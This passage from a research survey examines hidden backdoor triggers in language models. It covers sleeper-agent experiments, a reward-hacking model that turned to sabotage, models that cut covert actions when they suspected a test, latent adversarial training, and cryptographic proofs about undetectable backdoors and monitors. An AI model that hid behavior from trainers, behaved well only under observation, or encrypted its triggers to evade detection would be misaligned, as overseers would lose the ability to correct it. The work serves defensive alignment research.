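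Critics doubted even the conditional claim, because training might affect naturally arising deception differently. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a model with a goal of its own would misbehave in a wide range of situations, whenever it predicted that it could succeed, rather than only in response to a single string or date. It would therefore act more like a model with thousands of triggers. Safety training would come across many of them, and correcting those might remove the general tendency to misbehave.

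Hubinger answered in The Inside View that this was possible but that nobody could predict the outcome without running the experiment. He said his red team had already tested something similar. Many of their prompts mentioned deployment and came close to the trigger, and training on them had only taught the models to recognize the trigger more precisely.

Belrose's argument is good against triggers that can also occur during training. If a model defects whenever it thinks it can get away with it, and is sometimes wrong about this during training, the trainers will get many chances to correct it. But the argument is weaker against a model that defects only on strong evidence of deployment, such as the factors of RSA-2048, because that model may never make a mistake that the trainers can correct.

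Another objection is that the sleeper models were only playing a part. In an AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan compared them to an actor improvising as a chef, who will change what he does if someone changes the script but never has a chef's motives. Hubinger mostly accepted the comparison. He suspected that the models were still following instructions underneath and had absorbed an instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. But he argued that their bad behavior still depended on their reasoning about how to fool the trainers, and he wanted to study that dependence.

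To test the link between scratchpad and behavior, the team rewrote the scratchpads. A model in a 2023 setting inserted a vulnerability when its scratchpad contained a plan to do so, and a model in a 2024 setting wrote safe code when its scratchpad contained a plan to write safe code. This shows that the models used what was on their scratchpads, but not that they reasoned from a goal to an action, because the inserted text stated the action outright. A model that did whatever its first line stated would have behaved the same way. Hubinger agreed that this was a plausible reading.

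He had better evidence that the models could apply their goal to new cases. In a 2024 setting, one model had to say whether a Python function was safe. It reasoned that this function and a second one were both unsafe, and that the user might not know about the second. It then warned the user about the first function and recommended the second. The team had never trained it to do this.

The models were less impressive on other tests. The team offered to partly fulfill a model's true goal if the model admitted it. Scratchpad models sometimes tried to calculate whether to accept, but they made up the numbers and often got the arithmetic wrong. The original model, which had no backdoor, confessed to a hidden goal more often than the sleeper models did, apparently because it was going along with the premise. Hubinger attributed these results to the models' limited abilities, as they were of the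 Claude 2 generation.

A more technical criticism was that safety training had given the models no reason to unlearn the backdoor. A model trained on a mix of backdoor examples and good examples would be expected to learn both behaviors, since the trigger shows which one to use. The team had trained on the same two sets one after the other, and models routinely retain what they learned earlier in training, so perhaps they should be expected to retain a backdoor too. Hubinger replied that this couldn't be the full explanation, because safety training did remove the backdoor from some models.

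The same reasoning explains why safety training seems fragile in one setting and backdoors seem durable in another. Filan mentioned research in which about 20 cents' worth of fine-tuning undid a model's safety training. Hubinger replied that people who undo safety training can train on the kinds of prompts where they want the model's behavior to change. His team was trying to change behavior on prompts it had chosen not to train on. Trainers facing an RSA-2048 trigger would have no choice, because they couldn't construct the prompts that set it off.

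One critic asked how people would have reacted to the reverse experiment, in which researchers trained a model to be kind in certain situations and later training couldn't remove the kindness. Few people would have taken this as proof that alignment is stable. Hubinger said he would have considered it important evidence. Another participant noted that the two cases aren't symmetrical. A model has to behave well almost everywhere to be safe, so kindness in certain situations wouldn't be enough, but a single harmful behavior that training can't remove can make an otherwise good model dangerous.

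The experiments show that some language models can keep a hidden behavior through training that penalizes it everywhere the trainers look. Deception that arises naturally could be easier or harder to remove, and Hubinger thought it would be hard to predict which. He compared the sleeper models to mice in medical research, where a treatment that works in mice may not work in people.

### Models that recognize a test

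Researchers have since tried to remove the backdoors by perturbing the models' activations and to detect them with probes, simple classifiers applied to those activations. Others have looked at whether models with no planted trigger also behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had given a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real coding environments where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began doing things nobody had trained it to do, such as attempting sabotage. Safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it continued to misbehave as an agent carrying out tasks with tools.

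The researchers deliberately set up the conditions for cheating but did not plant a trigger in this model. It still developed something like a trigger, because its safety training covered one kind of situation and not another. Trainers can easily produce agent tasks, however, and more varied safety training was an effective remedy. This supports Belrose's side of the argument as long as trainers can produce the situations that matter.

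In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and OpenAI published a study of training against scheming. They taught OpenAI's o3 model written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test, and trained it to reason about these principles before acting. Across a wide range of tests unlike its training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

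But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made them take fewer covert actions. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% came from the model getting better at recognizing tests. The sleeper models' scores on red-team prompts had the same ambiguity, but Hubinger's team could resolve it by typing the trigger, whereas nobody had a known trigger to try on o3.

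More realistic tests would help with a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test. If the trainers can remove those signs, the model will misbehave during testing and they can correct it. But more realistic tests wouldn't help with a model that treats every input as a test unless the input contains proof that it isn't one, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

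## Latent adversarial training: changing activations instead of inputs

More realistic tests don't help if nobody can produce the trigger. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of the RSA-2048 problem suggested letting the adversary edit the model instead of its inputs. If the model contains a rule like "if RSA-2048 is factored, do bad", a small edit can turn it into "do bad". The model then misbehaves on any input, and the trainers can penalize the misbehavior without factoring RSA-2048.

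Latent adversarial training assumes that a small edit to a model's activations can make a deceptive model hostile but can't do the same to a good one. The participant found this intuitive but noticed an exception. A good model might have a part that predicts what a hostile opponent would do, and a small edit could connect this part to the model's own actions. The adversary would then flag a useful ability as a danger.

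Someone replied that the edit might work in practice, but that a model could implement the rule in an arbitrarily obfuscated way. There might be no recognizable "if" to delete, and making the model act as though it had seen the factors could require an arbitrarily large change. Comparing the suspicious part with a harmless one wouldn't solve the problem either, because determining whether two circuits compute the same function generally takes a great deal of computation.

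In the earlier example of a program that erases the disk when a user types the right password, anyone who can edit the program can delete the password check, and the program will then erase the disk at once. But if the programmer has encrypted the erasing instructions with the password as the key, deleting the check won't erase the disk, because the instructions are still encrypted. In principle, a model's bad behavior could be encrypted in the same way, with the factors of RSA-2048 as the key. Ordinary training seems very unlikely to produce this kind of encryption, though a skilled attacker might.

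### The Agent and the Surgeon

Researchers pursuing this suggestion have mostly changed activations rather than weights. Christiano considered this approach in 2018, and Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training*, posted on the Alignment Forum on 29 June 2022, turned it into a training procedure. Jermyn described the method as a form of relaxed adversarial training.

Jermyn calls the model in training the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. After the Agent processes an ordinary input, the Surgeon receives the input, the activations and the output, and searches for a change to the activations that makes the output much worse. The trainers then update the Agent's weights so that it does better despite the change. Jermyn compares these changes to intrusive thoughts. The Surgeon can force the Agent to "think" of hurting people while it reads a harmless prompt, and training should teach the Agent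 not to act on the thought.

The Surgeon doesn't need to be intelligent. It can follow the gradient of the loss, or try random changes and keep the ones that do the most damage. Jermyn wanted it to be much simpler than the Agent, like a fuzzer that feeds strange data to software to make it fail, because a sophisticated Surgeon might have a goal of its own and train the Agent to serve it. Hubinger's overseer raises a similar worry. Jermyn suspected that a simple Surgeon could still find useful changes in a much larger Agent, but he had no evidence for this and thought the approach would be much less appealing if he was wrong.

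Like Christiano, Jermyn wanted to limit the adversary's control over the activations. He would keep the Surgeon out of the last few layers and check those with interpretability tools. In the other layers, the Surgeon might change at most 10% of the activations, each by a modest amount, such as adding 5 but not a billion.

Trainers will notice if the limits are too loose, because the Agent will fail every time. Limits that are too tight are harder to notice, because a Surgeon that can't reach the bad behavior finds no failures, just as it would with a safe model.

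### A network with one switch

The method changes one thing in the formula for adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(h(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\; y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the part of the network before the adversary's change and $h$ is the part after it. Together they contain the weights $\theta$. The output the trainers want for each training input $x_i$ is $y_i$. The adversary adds a list of numbers $\delta_i$, one for each activation, and the size of the whole list can't exceed $\varepsilon$. In the experiments on language models, this size is usually the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. If the adversary changed the input instead, the formula would contain $f(x_i + \delta_i)$.

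Suppose a small network has four activations in its middle layer, and the fourth holds the result of the factorization check: 1 if the input contains the factors of RSA-2048 and 0 otherwise. The later layers mix good and bad behavior, using the fourth activation as the proportion of bad behavior. When the input is a recipe, the middle layer holds (0.8, −0.3, 0.5, 0) and the network gives a good answer, with a loss of 0.1. A fully bad answer would have a loss of 10, and a mixture's loss would fall proportionally between the two.

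The adversary tries small changes and finds that raising the fourth activation by 0.1 raises the loss from 0.1 to 1.09. It keeps going in that direction until it has added (0, 0, 0, 1), which $\varepsilon = 1$ allows. The loss is now 10, and the network misbehaves as if the recipe contained the factors. A wrong pair of factors gives no hint about the right pair, but the adversary doesn't need one because it changes the activations after the check has finished.

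The trainers can now correct the bad behavior. With $c$ for the result of the check, $b$ for the bad behavior and $M$ for the output, the weights $\theta_b$ that produce only the bad behavior receive the signal

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial M}\;(c + \delta)\;\frac{\partial b}{\partial \theta_b}$$

$c$ is 0 on every input the trainers can produce, so ordinary adversarial training doesn't change these weights. In latent adversarial training, $c + \delta$ is 1, so the penalty does change them. A more exact check, which the sleeper models seem to have learned, wouldn't prevent this, because the adversary overrides its result.

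### When the switch is out of reach

This toy network is about as easy to attack as a network could be. A commenter on *Latent Adversarial Training* described a harder case, in which the activation that records a factorization is very large when the factors are present. Suppose this activation is 100 for a match instead of 1, and the later layers divide it by 100. The network behaves the same as before on every input, but an adversary limited to a change of 1 gets only a hundredth of the way to the bad behavior, and the loss rises only to about 0.2.

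The adversary could make small changes to many earlier activations that together switch on the large one. The commenter thought this might be as hard as factoring RSA-2048, if the only way were to imitate the factors, and proposed letting the Surgeon make a few large changes or many small ones, within a limit on their total size.

One respondent preferred to base the limit on the network's weights. If weights and inputs are no larger than about 1, then the activations in a network with $d$ layers of $N$ neurons can't grow much beyond $N^d$. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, that is $10^{30}$, which hardly limits the Surgeon. The respondent also mentioned a tighter bound, based on how much each layer can stretch the numbers it receives.

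Spreading the result over many activations has a similar effect. Suppose 100 activations each equal 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and the network misbehaves only if their average exceeds one half. Without a match, the smallest change that triggers the misbehavior raises all 100 by slightly more than 0.5, which is a change of size just over $0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 5$. An adversary with $\varepsilon = 1$ can't make this change. An adversary with $\varepsilon = 10$ could, but may not find it, because small steps in the right direction don't affect the loss until the average passes one half. It might do better in a later layer, if one exists, where the network has combined the 100 results into one.

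One commenter went further and doubted that choosing which activations to change is any easier than searching for a bad input. The doubt may be right for many failures, but it is wrong for the network with one switch, where the adversary has to try four activations instead of factoring a 617-digit number.

Jermyn recognized that an Agent could become "inscrutable", for example by doing its calculations in encrypted form. He thought this unlikely in a model that isn't trying to deceive anyone, but he was worried about deceptive models. The only solution he saw was to start early, because he suspected that deception would begin as a simple circuit that detects training, connected to a switch between good and bad behavior. A Surgeon could find this switch and make the model reveal itself before it had learned to hide anything. He thought the method would come too late once a model was robustly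 deceptive.

This plan depends on deception developing gradually. A commenter worried that more capable models might skip the stage at which a small change reveals their deception, and suggested strengthening the Surgeon as the model improves. Another participant expected sudden deception to be more likely in a model assembled from pretrained pieces than in one built from scratch.

The training might make a model harder to interpret. When a commenter raised this, another answered that a model could deliberately hide its activations only if it knew what they were and could control them, which would be very difficult. But the switch can be rescaled without the model intending it. Rescaling it from 1 to 100 cuts the loss under attack from 10 to about 0.2 without changing the bad behavior, so training may well move in that direction. The usual penalty on large weights would discourage this somewhat.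 Whether training removes the bad behavior or just moves it out of the attack's reach depends on which is easier for gradient descent, and a trainer who sees only the falling loss can't tell which has happened.

### Changes that no input could cause

An adversary with too much freedom causes the opposite problem, because it can produce harmful behavior that no real input would cause. Suppose a harmless security assistant has two activations. The first is 1 when the assistant is predicting what an attacker would do, and the second is 1 when it is about to run a command. On real inputs they are never both 1, because the assistant never runs the attacks it predicts. But when the assistant is predicting an attack, the adversary can set the second activation to 1, which makes the assistant run the attack.

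The trainers penalize the assistant for something no input could make it do. The assistant might learn an extra safeguard, which would be harmless or even useful, but it might also get worse at predicting attacks, the task its users need it for.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that a network's layers generally can't produce every combination of activations. They think this makes the method promising, because an adversary that can go beyond real inputs may compensate for the failures that developers don't find. They change activations to help models cope with inputs that nobody anticipated, not to protect them from attackers who can change activations.

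For the RSA-2048 problem, the adversary has to reach activations that some possible input would cause but that no *available* input does. It has no general way to distinguish these from activations that no input would cause, because it would have to determine whether a matching input exists, and the method was supposed to avoid that search. Hubinger's version of relaxed adversarial training assigns impossible conditions zero probability. Latent adversarial training has only $\varepsilon$, the limit on the size of the change to the activations. This is a crude substitute, because a small change can be one that no input would cause, and a large change can be exactly what the factors would cause. Casper and colleagues found it hard to interpret the size of a change or to choose the limit in a principled way.

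### Removing backdoors without the trigger

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in several models and then trained them further on data without the triggers. In this second stage, they compared latent adversarial training with random changes to the activations and with ordinary adversarial training. For text, their "ordinary" version changed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the network. On language tasks, they therefore compared changing the embeddings with changing activations a few layers later, and both adversaries could make changes that no real text would produce.

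Making a model more robust usually worsens its performance on normal data, so the team ran each method many times with different settings and plotted the best trade-offs. A larger area under the resulting curve means better trade-offs. The table shows how much more latent adversarial training increased this area than ordinary adversarial training did, where the paper gives a figure.

| Task | Model | Planted trigger | Result for backdoor removal |
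|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling photos | ResNet-50 | a square patch pasted on the photo | 68% greater improvement |
| Labeling photos | ResNet-50 | a natural feature of the photo | 1.5% greater improvement |
| Detecting injuries in stories | DeBERTa-v3-large | a specific mislabeled story | 1.0% greater improvement |
| Writing text, trained on Anthropic's preference data | Llama-2-7b-chat | a keyword | better |
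| Writing text, trained on BeaverTails data | Llama-2-7b-chat | a keyword | worse |

The one large advantage was for pasted patches. The two methods performed almost equally on natural features, which are more like the signs a deceptive model might notice. Latent adversarial training also did better against 18 kinds of image attack that the team kept out of training, again by 68%, so it can help with failures that trainers didn't foresee.

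The text generation results are the most relevant to language models and the least reassuring. The team planted the same eight backdoors in both experiments, altering 25 training examples for each so that a keyword led to a nonsensical string. Changing only the rest of the data reversed which method worked better. With some settings, further training on clean data made the backdoors stronger under all three methods, including random changes.

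Casper and colleagues could see this because they knew the keywords. Trainers who faced an RSA-2048 trigger would not know whether they had weakened the backdoor or strengthened it. The team also found the method sensitive to the choice of layer, so they tried several and kept one that gave good clean and robust performance. Trainers can tune the method this way against failures they can produce, but they could not test whether the same settings work against an RSA-2048 trigger.

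### Aiming at a known kind of harm

Casper's adversary looked for any change that raised the loss. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, told the adversary what to look for. In this *targeted* version, the adversary has an example of a bad output, $\tilde{y}_i$, and searches for the change that makes the model most likely to produce it:

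$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(h(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\; \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

The trainers then update the model to give the good output despite the change. Sheshadri and colleagues usually changed activations at four evenly spaced layers instead of one.

To test this on backdoors, they used five language models that another team had trained to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a certain keyword. They assumed that whoever was removing the backdoor didn't know the keyword and knew only roughly what the bad behavior was. So they gave the adversary harmful answers from a separate dataset instead of the models' own triggered answers. They ran direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model to prefer one of two answers, with and without the changes to activations. Another model then scored the answers for safety, with higher scores for safer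 ones.

| Keyword | Original model, with keyword | After DPO, with keyword | After DPO and latent training, with keyword | After DPO and latent training, no keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone left four models with negative scores and strengthened the backdoor in the fifth. Adding latent adversarial training made a large difference every time. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

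After latent adversarial training, the keyword still lowers the safety score by 1.1 to 3.9 points, with the largest drop for ILoveAppleJuice. Some of this gap may arise because the odd string in the prompt affects the scoring model. For the other three keywords, the score with the keyword is higher than the original model's score without it, so those backdoors had lost most of their effect.

The team also trained the models with approximate versions of the keywords that a red team had reconstructed. Scores with latent adversarial training rose a little more, but DPO with these near misses still left most of the backdoors in place. This fits the result Hubinger's team got when it trained its sleeper models on near misses.

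Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that the method appears to solve the problem posed by Hubinger's sleeper models, but their evidence doesn't go that far. They didn't test it on those models, and the models they did use all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, whereas Hubinger's team found that backdoors were most persistent in its largest models. They also knew roughly what bad behavior their adversary should elicit. A trainer who suspects harmful answers can easily collect examples, but a deceptive model might misbehave in a way its trainers never thought to collect examples of, such as slipping a subtle flaw into the code it writes.

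### What it costs, and what it leaves behind

Searching for changes to activations takes much less computation than searching for text, because text consists of separate words and the adversary can't follow a gradient smoothly from one to the next. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two approaches on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Training Llama-2-7B-chat with changes to its embeddings and activations took nine times as much computation as ordinary refusal training, while R2D2, which searches for text, took 6,558 times as much. In practice, latent adversarial training used about 1/36 as many GPU hours as R2D2, and the resulting model was about as robust or more robust against nearly every attack.

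On the newer Llama-3-8B-instruct, an attack that writes the beginning of a harmful answer and lets the model continue succeeded 49% of the time against the original model, 14% after refusal training, and 7% after refusal training with latent changes. Ordinary performance suffered more this time. Training with latent changes lowered the MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone left it unchanged. The model trained with latent changes would also still explain how to make a Molotov cocktail to someone who claimed to be asking for a history class.

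Another of their experiments examined whether the method removes bad behavior or only suppresses it. They trained models to forget hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking, then tried to bring it back by training repeatedly on just two examples. This recovered 74.7% of the lost performance on average with ordinary forgetting methods, compared with 59.9% with latent adversarial training. The method made the knowledge harder to recover, but more than half of the lost performance still returned almost immediately, which suggests that the models had kept much of the knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that their results support, but don't confirm, the idea that the method removes the responsible circuitry.

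For an RSA-2048 trigger, suppressing the bad behavior might be enough if the suppression held when the model received the factors, since nobody would be retraining the model on examples of that behavior. But the factors would produce their own change in the activations, and the trainers would have no measurement of its size.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The idea continued to attract interest in 2025. Open Philanthropy linked to *Latent Adversarial Training* in a February list of technical safety research it wanted to fund, as did the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project in an August set of learning-theory problems. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examined how the training affects a model's internal representation of refusing a request, a question about jailbreaks more than about hidden triggers.

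A related defense tries to work out the change in activations that a trigger would cause. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) does this for classifiers, using the model's weights and a small sample of data similar to its training data. This could avoid much of the guesswork about $\varepsilon$. But a classifier's backdoor sends inputs to one label from a known list, so the defender can consider each label in turn, and there is no such list of everything a language model might do.

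Testing a repaired model with its original trigger may also overstate how well the repair worked. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) argues that a defense can neutralize the known trigger but leave a backdoor that other triggers can still activate. Sheshadri's evaluation used the original keywords, so it can't rule this out.

The sleeper models still have a reputation for resisting treatment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (August 2026) concludes that training a model's behavior is not a dependable way to clean it once it has learned a hidden malicious policy. That conclusion is based on the original sleeper experiments, which didn't include latent adversarial training, so it is not evidence that the method fails. Independent tests on a range of backdoors would be much better evidence either way, but they seem to be scarce. It is also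 not publicly clear whether any major developer uses the method on its leading models, which are far larger than the ones in these experiments.

Some researchers want to use the same changes for testing as well as training. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, compares this to engineering, where a building might have to withstand five times the greatest expected load. Testers could similarly check whether a model stays safe under small changes to its activations or weights. The comparison works less well for RSA-2048. Engineers can estimate the load on a floor, but nobody can measure how far the factors would push a model's activations, so a tester wouldn't know how much safety margin, if any, a given $\varepsilon$ provides.

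It isn't clear whether anyone has tried latent adversarial training on a trigger that the trainers couldn't construct. Casper's and Sheshadri's teams used patches, keywords and other triggers that are easy to produce once someone knows them. The adversary never uses the trigger, so it would run the same way against a model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048. But a network may represent the result of a long exact calculation quite differently from the presence of a keyword, so success with keywords may not carry over.

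Researchers could test latent adversarial training on this problem without factoring RSA-2048. One team could multiply two large secret primes and build a model that misbehaves when it sees them. A second team would get the model and the product, but not the primes, and try to remove the bad behavior. The first team could then enter the primes to check whether the behavior remained. The result would depend heavily on how the first team built the check for the primes. If a single activation is 1 when the primes match, the second team would have a good chance of removing the behavior. If the first team instead used the primes as the key to encrypt the behavior, changing that activation would not help.

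## What cryptography and learning theory prove about hidden triggers

If someone encrypts a model's bad behavior, changing the model's activations may not expose it. Since 2022, cryptographers and learning theorists have proved results about how well a builder can hide a backdoor in principle and what a defender can still do.

### Backdoors that inspection can't find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by querying the model, if secure digital signatures exist. It also proves that, for certain simple networks, no efficient test can detect the backdoor even by reading all the weights and training data, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes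 a 2024 result by Andis Draguns and colleagues, who built a backdoor into a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. The backdoor is *unelicitable*, meaning that someone who has the model but not the trigger can't feasibly activate it.

In Christiano's example, an adversary that has read every weight knows what the trigger is and lacks only the factors. In the stronger 2022 result, the adversary can't even tell from the weights whether the model has a backdoor. Hubinger's overseer must become highly certain that a model is safe, but inspecting the finished weights can't provide that certainty where such backdoors are possible.

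### Recognizing the trigger when it arrives

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* distinguishes *static* detection, which examines a model before release without a particular input to check, from *dynamic* detection, which checks each input as it reaches the deployed model. Dynamic detection is easier because it only has to determine whether the current input is a trigger. A monitor that correctly identifies a trigger can block the model's output without anyone having to factor RSA-2048 beforehand.

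*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, which Christiano wrote with Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu, turns dynamic detection into a game between an attacker and a defender. They play with a fixed class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Each function takes a string of bits and answers 0 or 1. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $D$ and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
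2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from $D$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender must determine which.

The defender gets a complete description of one function, one input and the function's output on that input. It can also draw more random inputs and see the same function's outputs on them, but it never sees the other function. A defender that guesses at random wins half the time. The class is *$\varepsilon$-defendable* with confidence $1-\delta$ if some strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy.

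The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would always win. The attacker could pick two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which it was.

The order of the steps also matters. Consider the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing $f$, it could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 on the trigger and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 somewhere else. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a function that outputs 0 on the given input and 1 on some unrelated input. But the attacker must choose $f$ first, and $f$ will almost certainly output 0 on a random trigger. $f^*$ must then output 1 there, so the defender can reject any input on which the function outputs 1.

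### A game with 1,000 inputs

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely. Each function in the class answers 0 below some threshold and 1 from the threshold up, with at most one exception. The attacker chooses an $f$ with its threshold at 501 and no exception. The trigger is then drawn at random, and it is 700. Since $f$ answers 1 on 700, the attacker chooses an $f^*$ that answers 0 on 700 and agrees with $f$ everywhere else. The two functions differ on one input in 1,000, which $\varepsilon = 0.001$ allows.

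The defender receives $f^*$ and the number 700. It could find the exception by reading $f^*$, but it can also win using only the function's outputs. It draws 200 random inputs, evaluates $f^*$ on them, and fits a simple rule to the results. About 82% of such batches don't include 700. From those batches, the defender learns a threshold near 501 and predicts 1 for 700, but $f^*$ outputs 0. The defender repeats this with fresh batches and rejects the input because most of the predictions differ from the output of $f^*$. With $f$ and an ordinary input, the predictions would nearly always match the function's output, except perhaps very close to 501.

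This strategy, which ARC calls "distillation plus ensembling", needs batches small enough to miss the trigger but large enough for the defender to learn the rest of the function. More flexible classes of functions need larger batches. The usual measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the functions in a class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. Plain thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold function outputs 1 on a smaller number and 0 on a larger one. Allowing each function one exception raises it to 3.

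The paper's first main theorem gives the best confidence a defender with unlimited computing time can reach:

$$\max\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\cdot\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means the formula is exact only up to a constant factor. In the example, a defender with the best learning method and enough votes provably wins at least about 95% of the time.

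The defender does much worse if the class contains *every* function on the 1,000 inputs, because the class then has a VC dimension of 1,000. The attacker can choose $f$ by tossing a coin for each input, then change the answer on 700. The other 999 answers contain no information about the original answer on 700, so the defender can only guess.

According to ARC, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights. Defending a class of networks with ten billion weights would therefore require $\varepsilon$ to be far below one in ten billion. ARC thinks a deceptively aligned model would satisfy this condition. Ordinary training would encounter and remove any misbehavior that occurred more often than that on training inputs, assuming the amount of training data grows in line with the number of weights. A model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 meets the condition easily. A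 rare trigger is harder for an adversary to produce in advance, but it helps this defender because the defender's batches are less likely to contain it.

### When the defender has limited time

The strategy in the proof can take exponential time, so the paper also considers defenders limited to polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It calls a class *efficiently defendable* if such a defender can reach any desired confidence once $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

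Any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. A class is *efficiently PAC learnable* (for "probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm, given random examples of any function in the class, finds with high probability a rule that is right on nearly all inputs. The defender can use this algorithm to cast its votes. In an idealized model of computation where all programs can consult a shared random function, some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The paper conjectures that a similar example exists for ordinary programs, but leaves open whether any natural class has this property.

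A defense for decision trees can take very little computation. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, branching on each, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. Suppose inputs are random bit strings, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and $f^*$ may differ from $f$ on fewer than one input in $2^{40}$ (about a trillion). If the trigger reached a leaf within 20 steps in both trees, at most 40 bits would determine both answers. The trees would then differ on every input that shares those bits, which is at least one input in $2^{40}$ and breaks the limit. So the trigger must reach a leaf more than 20 steps deep in at least one tree.

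A random trigger has at most a 0.05% chance of reaching a leaf more than 20 steps deep in $f$, because there are at most 1,000 leaves and each one that deep receives at most one input in $2^{21}$. The deep leaf is therefore almost certainly in $f^*$. The defender can run each input once through the tree it was given and reject any that travels more than 20 steps. It will win more than 99.9% of the time without learning anything about the rest of the function.

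*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* calls a defense like this *mechanistic*, because it uses the way the function computed its answer. Such defenses can be harder to find for other classes. Thomas Read found an example among logical formulas. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two of its $n$ input bits are both 1. The backdoored one also outputs 1 when the first $n-1$ bits are all 1, so the two differ on a single input. On random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each combination of signals at least one time in eight, so a monitor that looks for rare combinations will find none. But rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that turns on only when the first $n-1$ bits are all 1.

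The paper proves that every fast defense fails for a rich enough class of functions, such as polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible, meaning that a program can scramble any two circuits with the same behavior so that nobody can efficiently tell the results apart. Under these assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's answer on the trigger alone, and a polynomial-time defender that has both the circuit and the trigger will do barely better than random guessing at detecting the change.

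### Would this catch the factors of RSA-2048?

Suppose an attacker has planted the RSA-2048 trigger in a coding assistant. The company using it trains several new models to imitate the assistant on ordinary inputs. None of those inputs contains the factors, so nothing in their training data teaches the copies the planted response. Years later, someone publishes the factors and a user pastes them into a prompt. The assistant writes sabotaged code, while the copies write normal code. A monitor that compares them can block the assistant's answer, even though nobody at the company could have produced the trigger during training.

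This would be a good answer to the thought experiment, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, because the trigger in the game is picked at random and whoever plants an RSA-2048 trigger chooses the number deliberately. ARC suggests studying games in which the attacker may choose any trigger that meets some condition that takes a lot of computation to check. RSA-2048 would need a different version, because its condition is easy to check but takes a lot of computation to meet.

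The monitor would also raise false alarms. In the game, the defender receives the trigger half the time, but a deployed model might receive it once in a billion inputs. A monitor that wrongly rejected 1% of ordinary inputs would raise ten million false alarms for every real trigger. The copies' outputs may also differ from the assistant's when there is no trigger, especially on subjects their training inputs didn't cover.

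Letting the defender abstain helps only partly. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes a method from 2020 that abstains if it finds two rules that both fit the known examples but disagree about the new input. Suppose the rules are plain thresholds, and the known answers are 0 for inputs up to 480 and 1 for inputs from 530. Every threshold that fits gives 1 for 700, so the defender answers, but it abstains on 500, where they disagree. If each rule may also have one exception anywhere, two rules that fit will disagree about any input outside the sample, and this simple method will abstain on all such inputs. A language model is far more flexible than that, so the method might well abstain on the factors of RSA-2048, but it would probably abstain on most other new inputs too.

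### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) remove any backdoor a model might have without first determining whether it has one. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their approach comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 27 + 45, a user can pick a random number, say 60, and make three other requests:

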